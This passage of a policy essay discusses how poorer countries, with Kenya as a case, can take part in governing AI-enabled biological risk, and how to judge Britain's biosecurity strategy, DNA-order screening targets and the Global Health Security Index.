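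Restrictions written elsewhere can also take away tools that poorer countries need. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) reports that a panellist at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 argued that open-source biological tools are critical in low-resource settings and that equating openness with danger is a mistake. The panellist would control tools according to what they can do and let vetted researchers keep access to the riskier ones. This is close to the managed access that American and British experts propose.

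### Rules where the models are built

A fair objection is that rules for AI models have to come from the countries where the developers are based. If Malawi passed a law requiring OpenAI to run a test, the company could ignore the law or stop offering its product there. It would also take 190 governments much longer to agree on a testing standard than the two or three that host the leading companies.

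This is right about enforcement against the largest companies, but that is only part of the job. The Global Risk Index found biological AI tools in 76 countries. Every government also has laboratories to inspect, hospitals that must recognise an unusual outbreak and, in most cases, scientists who order DNA. The rules for these tasks have to come from the country itself or at least suit it.

The objection also doesn't justify silence about the models. A person in any country can download an open-weight model, so people outside the United States bear part of the risk that American regulators accept on their behalf. Abungu and colleagues want everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over AI development abroad. NTI similarly advises these governments to press for regulation in the countries where developers work, while making sure it doesn't hinder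 uses in health care. Neither proposal requires giving Malawi a veto. Requiring the EU or the United States to ask affected governments for comments and answer them in writing would be a modest start and wouldn't slow regulators much.

### Whether this is a rich country's worry

A second objection is that poorer countries have more urgent things to do, and the numbers support it. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. After the laboratory trial, forecasters gave a major outbreak caused by people, with or without AI, a median probability of 0.2% for 2028. To match malaria in expected deaths that year, such an outbreak would have to kill 300 million people:

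0.2% × 300 million = 600,000

The comparison leaves out economic damage and any growth in the risk after 2028, but a health minister who puts malaria first is making a sensible decision.

However, the objection only applies to spending a lot on AI-enabled biological risk. It isn't a reason for a government to skip meetings where others decide which tools its scientists may use. Having one official work on the subject a day a week costs very little. Some larger spending helps with both problems, because a laboratory that can identify an unexplained fever is useful whether the cause is malaria, Ebola or something engineered. Vital Strategies' *Foundations & Futures*, which examined readiness for AI in public health in 83 countries, concludes that AI can't make up for weak public health systems. A poor country should probably pay its laboratory technicians before it buys AI monitoring software.

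If rich countries rank this risk higher than poor ones do, they should pay more of the cost of dealing with it. That includes plane tickets and salaries for officials from poorer countries, whose governments would reasonably spend the money on bed nets instead.

### Pathogens as a bargaining chip

The talks on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement show that poorer countries can hold out against richer countries when they have something the richer countries need. New pathogens often appear in poorer countries, and vaccine companies need samples or genetic sequences quickly.

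In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza under which manufacturers that use shared samples promise vaccines, money or other benefits in return.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other pathogens. According to Think Global Health, 124 countries approved it in 2025. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement can't open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, so developing countries can delay the treaty by rejecting a weak annex. They have used this power in the dispute over anonymous access to sequences.

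This influence is real, but so far it has only stopped a text these countries disliked and hasn't delivered any vaccines. Withholding samples is also dangerous, because the country that does it is likely to suffer first if the outbreak grows. Samples lose bargaining value once a sequence is public, because a company can then order the DNA or train a model on the data without asking the country where the virus appeared. The dispute over anonymous downloads is therefore about whether poorer countries keep any leverage.

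The same position could help them with AI. Biological AI tools depend heavily on good data, and developers know little about many of the pathogens and people in low- and middle-income countries. A group of governments could share new datasets through controlled access, on condition that their own scientists can use the resulting tools and get training. They would have to agree on terms before an outbreak, because delays during one could kill people. They would also have to act together, because otherwise a developer could get data from whichever country asked for least.

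### Kenya

Kenya already has most of the pieces of a policy on AI and biology. It published a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025, after NTI's count. Biosecurity isn't one of the strategy's three pillars, which are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. A 2023 bill in Parliament would create a professional society for AI and robotics and require licences, but Okolo and Raji report criticism that it is too narrow and lacks effective enforcement.

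Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 created the National Biosafety Authority, which regulates genetically modified organisms. A laboratory that wants to modify a virus needs the Authority's approval. The Act probably doesn't cover someone who only designs a sequence on a computer, or who buys synthetic DNA and hasn't yet put it into an organism. Nigeria extended its biosafety agency's mandate to biosecurity and synthetic biology through a 2019 amendment. Kenya could do the same, though amending a law takes longer than any of the steps below.

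Kenya is unusually well placed in international forums. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1976, and the Kenyan ambassador Cleopa Mailu chaired the annual meeting held in 2021. As a founder of the network of AI institutes, Kenya can also raise questions that most African governments have no forum to raise.

Kenya's cheapest first step is to make one official responsible for AI and biology, with a counterpart in each of the digital ministry, the Biosafety Authority and the mission in Geneva. These officials would need a shared one-page position and perhaps a day a week each. Without this arrangement, the Kenyans at the AI network and those at the Biological Weapons Convention may never learn what the other group knows.

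Kenya could next use its seat in the network to ask the British and American institutes for a regular briefing on what new models can do in biology and how well their safeguards hold, without asking for the dangerous test questions. It could then pass the general findings on to other African governments. This would mainly take staff time, but the larger institutes would have to agree.

Kenya could also regulate DNA orders without a new law. Its science commission, NACOSTI, already licenses researchers and could require them, as a licence condition, to buy from suppliers that screen orders. It could also give suppliers an easy way to confirm that a licence is genuine, which should shorten the delays Kenyan researchers may face when they order from abroad. The commission would have to check that licensed researchers can afford to buy from these suppliers.

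### What would help

Article 36's *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* (2016) recommends equalising participation, building capacity and making the imbalance more visible. The table compares four measures aimed at the first two. The costs are rough estimates, including an assumed $4,000 for one person's flight and a week in Geneva.

| Remedy | Likely cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
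|---|---|---|---|
| Paid delegates | About $4,000 a person for each one-week meeting | Good for attendance, little on influence | A different person each time never learns the subject. |
| Regional centres | Millions of dollars a year for a new centre, far less for a few posts in an existing one | Moderate for laboratory practice, little on policy | Slow to build, and member states may disagree about priorities. |
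| Shared testing of AI models | A few salaries if a larger institute shares its methods, or about $1.9 million to repeat the laboratory trial | Almost none so far in biology | Owners of the tests may hold back the most useful details. |
| Reserved seats | Close to nothing | They guarantee places but not influence | A seat stays empty if nobody pays for the person. |

Paying for delegates to attend is the best place to start because it works immediately. The BWC's sponsorship programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August session. Its funders included Kazakhstan and the Philippines as well as richer donors. At the assumed price per delegate, sponsoring all 33 would have cost about $132,000, or 7% of the cost of the laboratory trial. Hurst and colleagues want the programme to include more people who can't afford to come. Donors should also sponsor the same person for several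 years and pay for someone at home to help them prepare, because a newcomer can't do much with a negotiating text that has been through seven revisions.

Even a small delegation can make a difference if it attends. When delegates at the August session were deciding where to begin, Niger suggested a part of the draft on international cooperation, and they spent much of that day on it and the related scientific mechanism. Niger also proposed that the choice of scientific experts reflect equitable geographical "representation" instead of "distribution", wording meant to describe a result and not just an aspiration. Many delegations supported the change, although the United States did not join the consensus. Reserving seats can therefore meet political opposition even if it needs little money.

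The sensible choice for regional centres is to add a few AI specialists to existing bodies. Africa CDC, the African Union's public-health agency, has regional centres in five countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. Hurst and colleagues cite evidence that mentoring between professionals improves biosafety and the tracking of pathogens, but this evidence doesn't prove that mentoring would also help a country influence AI policy. Regional experts can also decide what to measure. GHS Index's *About the AHS Index* describes an African version of a global preparedness index. The African version covers 54 countries, and a group of African experts set its strategic direction.

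Shared testing would let poorer countries assess AI models themselves instead of relying on a company's summary. Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of the New Delhi panel reports plans for a Global South network on trustworthy AI and a pool of shared evaluation resources within one to two years. It isn't clear whether these will cover biology. A good first test would be whether a model gives accurate help with diseases common in the region, since testers wouldn't need to ask dangerous questions and health ministries would want the results anyway.

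The cheapest remedy is to change how meetings run. A chair can schedule the most important small-group meetings one after another, so that a country's only delegate can attend them all. This takes time, which the BWC working group is short of. Organisers can also use lists they already have to publish attendance by income group after each meeting, so that governments can see who is missing without counting the names themselves.

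## Checking whether the strategy is carried out

Much of what governments report about their national strategies shows the effort they made, but not whether it changed anything. Britain is a good case to study because it publishes regular progress reports on its whole biosecurity strategy.

### Four kinds of measure

Activity means meetings, workshops and documents. Output means rules in force, money spent and equipment in use. Performance means how well a measure works in an exercise or a real outbreak. Reduced risk, the purpose of the strategy, means outbreaks become less likely or do less harm.

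British policy on screening DNA orders shows the difference between activity, output, performance and reduced risk. The quarterly meetings of the expert panel that advises the government on screening are activity. The voluntary guidance of 2024, which the panel recommended, is an output, although a binding rule would be a stronger one. Measuring performance would require placing test orders and counting how many the suppliers caught. Reduced risk would mean that fewer dangerous people obtain dangerous DNA, but there are no statistics on that.

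Officials can rarely observe reduced risk, because large outbreaks caused by people are so rare. Suppose the chance of one each year was 0.2%, the forecasters' median for 2028, and that good strategies halved it. The chance of ten years without an outbreak would barely change:

0.998<sup>10</sup> ≈ 98%, and 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99%

A decade without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the strategies had worked. Economists can instead estimate the benefit. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Such an estimate can help a minister choose between measures, but it rests on assumptions about how likely an attack is, so it can't confirm afterwards that screening prevented one.

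An official should record what a body has spent, and on what, separately from what ministers and companies have announced. For example, WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the contribution from OpenAI and Anthropic to Britain's new lab, worth up to £200 million, consists of credits for using their models. The lab can't use these credits to pay staff or buy sequencing machines.

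### Britain's promises and results

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) lists two years of achievements and what ministers hoped to do in the next 12 months. The government's second progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), came out a year later. The table compares five of the aims in the first report with the results.

| Promise in July 2025 | Result by July 2026 | Mark |
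|---|---|---|
| Make the Biothreats Radar, an online display of current biological threats, fully operational across the UK's four nations | 14 departments and agencies use it, and officials used it in a hantavirus outbreak. The government doesn't confirm that all four nations have it. | Done, or nearly |
| Hold a national pandemic exercise | Exercise Pegasus took place, with thousands of participants. The findings are due in winter 2026. | Done, result unknown |
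| Expand rapid genetic testing for respiratory disease from 10 NHS trusts to up to 30 | 18 hospital sites are in the network. | Partly done |
| Implement the guidance on screening DNA orders, and make it law if necessary | Officials surveyed how many suppliers and users follow it, but the report gives no figure. | Unmeasurable from public evidence |
| Develop "proportionate policy solutions" for biological data and for biology combined with new technologies | The government issued guidance on protecting genomic data and plans to look at options for a law on AI-enabled biological risks. | Unmeasurable as worded |

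The genetic testing uses metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it may find a pathogen nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. The average time to diagnosis was seven hours, against two to three days for standard tests. This is the best figure in either report because it measures performance and compares it with what would have happened otherwise. The promise was weaker, because "up to 30" sets no minimum. The government also switched from counting trusts to counting sites, and one trust can run several hospitals.

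A related programme found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples, but the government doesn't report how often the test missed an infection or attributed one to the wrong microbe.

The Radar is an example of how one project can be reported as progress several times. In a statement of October 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), ministers counted a prototype among the first year's results. In 2025 the government listed the Radar as created, although its case study described a prototype that had reached officials that May. The tool improved each year, but a reader who saw only the 2025 list of achievements would have thought the work was further along than it was.

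The government has mostly postponed its decision on DNA orders. In 2025 it promised to make the guidance law "if deemed necessary and appropriate", and in 2026 it promised to determine whether to do so. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering legislation. IFP describes mandatory screening as a British priority, which goes further than the government's wording.

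Ministers sometimes reported an activity when they had promised an output. They promised to complete a response plan for respiratory pandemics, and a year later reported that officials had tested one during Exercise Pegasus. Similarly, British laboratories completed an exercise in spotting signs of genetic engineering in DNA data, but the government didn't publish how well they did.

The government may have a good reason for not disclosing the score, since a low one could encourage an attacker, and both reports acknowledge that some work must stay secret. In that case, it could show the score to members of Parliament with security clearance, so that somebody outside the ministries knows it.

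### Where outsiders disagree

The UK government says it has made progress on all 15 outcomes in its strategy and is on track to deliver every medium-term commitment by 2028. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls the strategy world-leading but says implementation in the first year was slower than anticipated. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides*, which assesses the 2025 report, concludes that new capabilities won't meet the goals without investment and a shared plan for using them.

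Mauroni is more favourable in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*. He thinks British officials gain from planning separately for each kind of biological risk, which he finds American strategies generally fail to do, though he notes criticism of the slow roll-out of Britain's surveillance network. Christopher East's 2026 stocktake for the Council on Strategic Risks, excerpted by Homeland Security News Wire, starts from the council's 2023 view that the strategy was an important step but needed "sustained attention on implementation".

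Both sides can be right, because the early commitments were easy to meet. In its 2023 strategy, the UK Government promised to "scope" the Radar, "facilitate" simpler data exchange and "develop" a communications campaign. The 2025 report repeats these items almost word for word in the past tense. Scoping something is hard to fail at, so the government could meet every commitment and still make slow progress.

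When the strategy came out, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for milestones and measurable targets for each outcome. The government later created a monitoring framework with metrics for every outcome, so many of the numbers needed to settle the disagreement probably exist, but it kept the framework internal. A committee of the UK Parliament has criticised the government for publishing too little detail on its security commitments and asked for yearly updates. The government could easily respond by publishing the metrics that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the share of DNA suppliers following the guidance.

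Britain should also ask the countries it helps whether the help was what they needed, since their governments are best placed to judge. Britain reports spending over £5 million on projects to reduce biological threats in 52 countries, or roughly £100,000 each on average. The number of countries is a poor measure of the help they got. It is more useful to report that one programme in Africa, run with Canada, the United States and Italy, led three more countries to join the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and helped 18 countries with legislation.

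### Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio's four targets for DNA screening apply worldwide and are more precise than most of Britain's promises. The table shows who could measure each target.

| Target for 2030 | Who could measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers | National regulators, and NIST for suppliers to American laboratories | How well they screen, and how much each company sells |
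| An attacker can't easily identify which suppliers might let an order through | Vetted testers who use only public information | What attackers learn privately |
| Legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily | An independent survey of prices, delays and refusals | Researchers who have given up ordering |
| 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests | NIST or other trusted testers who place trial orders | Dangerous customers who look legitimate, and threats the testers didn't think of |

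The last target is easy to misread as a 90% detection rate. It is the share of suppliers that pass, and how many sequences a supplier must catch to pass depends on the test. Suppliers that don't screen can't pass, so the 90% presumably refers to those that do. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed, the share of all companies that screened well would be:

80% × 90% = 72%

IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, so about 56 of them could still fall short with both targets met.

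Sentinel Bio argues that this level is enough, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen may be caught or never try. In its model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%, and coverage of 70–80% reduces the risk meaningfully. The model depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, which nobody can check against experience because there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

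IFP supports the argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. This shows that uncertainty can deter criminals, but it fits poorly with the finding that low coverage of DNA suppliers is almost useless. The difference is probably that car thieves steal many cars, so a small risk each time adds up, while a biological attacker may need only a few orders.

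The target on uncertainty also conflicts with the American plan for a public list of Adherent Suppliers. IFP warns against such lists because they help attackers identify the suppliers that aren't listed. The US government could instead let approved institutions check a supplier's status privately, although foreign laboratories would need access too. If it keeps the public list, mandatory screening for all suppliers becomes more urgent.

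An average price would be a poor measure of easy access because it could hide long delays for laboratories in poorer countries. The survey should report results by country and include small universities. The cost of checking customers need not be a large obstacle. IFP cites a study in which a check with AI assistance cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

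Sentinel Bio shouldn't judge whether its own targets are met. Tessa Alexanian, who now leads its work on DNA security, helped build a screening tool that suppliers use. She also co-wrote *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025), which proposes that industry lead in developing standards. Her experience is valuable, but the tests need an assessor with no stake in any screening tool or in the targets.

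The targets may also go out of date before 2030. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, because of technical advances, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They also knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines, which the first target includes. A government that adopts these targets should review every year what counts as adequate screening, because 80% coverage with outdated checks would be falsely reassuring.

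### The Global Health Security Index

Most governments publish nothing like Britain's reports, so outsiders often turn to the Global Health Security Index. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce it with the research company Economist Impact. The 2021 edition scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and environmental risks. The average overall score was 38.9.

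The scores come from public information, such as whether a country's law requires suppliers to screen DNA orders. They therefore measure outputs more than performance and may underrate a government that does good work but publishes little. The 2021 edition also predates ChatGPT, so a good score is no evidence that a government is ready for AI-enabled biological risk.

COVID-19 damaged the index's reputation. The first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later had high death rates. Abbey and colleagues compared wealthy countries in 2020 and found that their scores did not predict how well they responded to the pandemic.

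Defenders of the index reply that countries with good laboratories count more of their deaths, and that rich countries have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both in 2023 and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception. The index seems to measure real capacity but not whether leaders use that capacity well. A health ministry can use the individual questions to find missing laws, but a higher total score doesn't prove that the country is safer.

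### Signs of failure

Missed deadlines are the easiest sign to spot that a strategy is not being carried out. Britain plans a large biosecurity centre at Harlow, north of London. *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in Trust the Evidence, a newsletter hostile to the government's approach, reports that the centre is due to open in 2038, 21 years after the original date and eight years after the strategy's target year of 2030. Large buildings often open late, so an official should find out which parts of a strategy depend on one and how that work will be done until it opens.

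An unfunded duty can fail even if every deadline is formally met. NIST's work on DNA screening in the United States, for example, depends on available funding. Reviewers can check whether a strategy lists a budget and staff number for each duty, and treat a duty with neither as an aspiration rather than a commitment.

Lapsed reviews are harder to notice because nobody announces them. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed an external advisory board meant to audit Britain's strategy. Neither progress report mentions the board, though both describe a group of the government's own scientific advisers. The board may be meeting in private. If so, the government could easily confirm this, and should at least publish how often the board meets and whether ministers accepted its advice.

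When governments report on their own progress, the other failures are harder to find. In June 2025 the UK Government marked as "closed" a recommendation from the public inquiry into COVID-19 to simplify how it prepares for emergencies, citing a new committee of ministers as part of its evidence. The government did set up the committee, but it also judged its own evidence sufficient, and only an exercise or an emergency can show whether the simpler structure works better.

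An outside check can be inexpensive. The World Health Organization runs Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts assess a country's readiness for health emergencies at its government's invitation. A country without its own think tanks could ask the visiting team to look at DNA orders and AI as well, and publish the team's scores beside its own.
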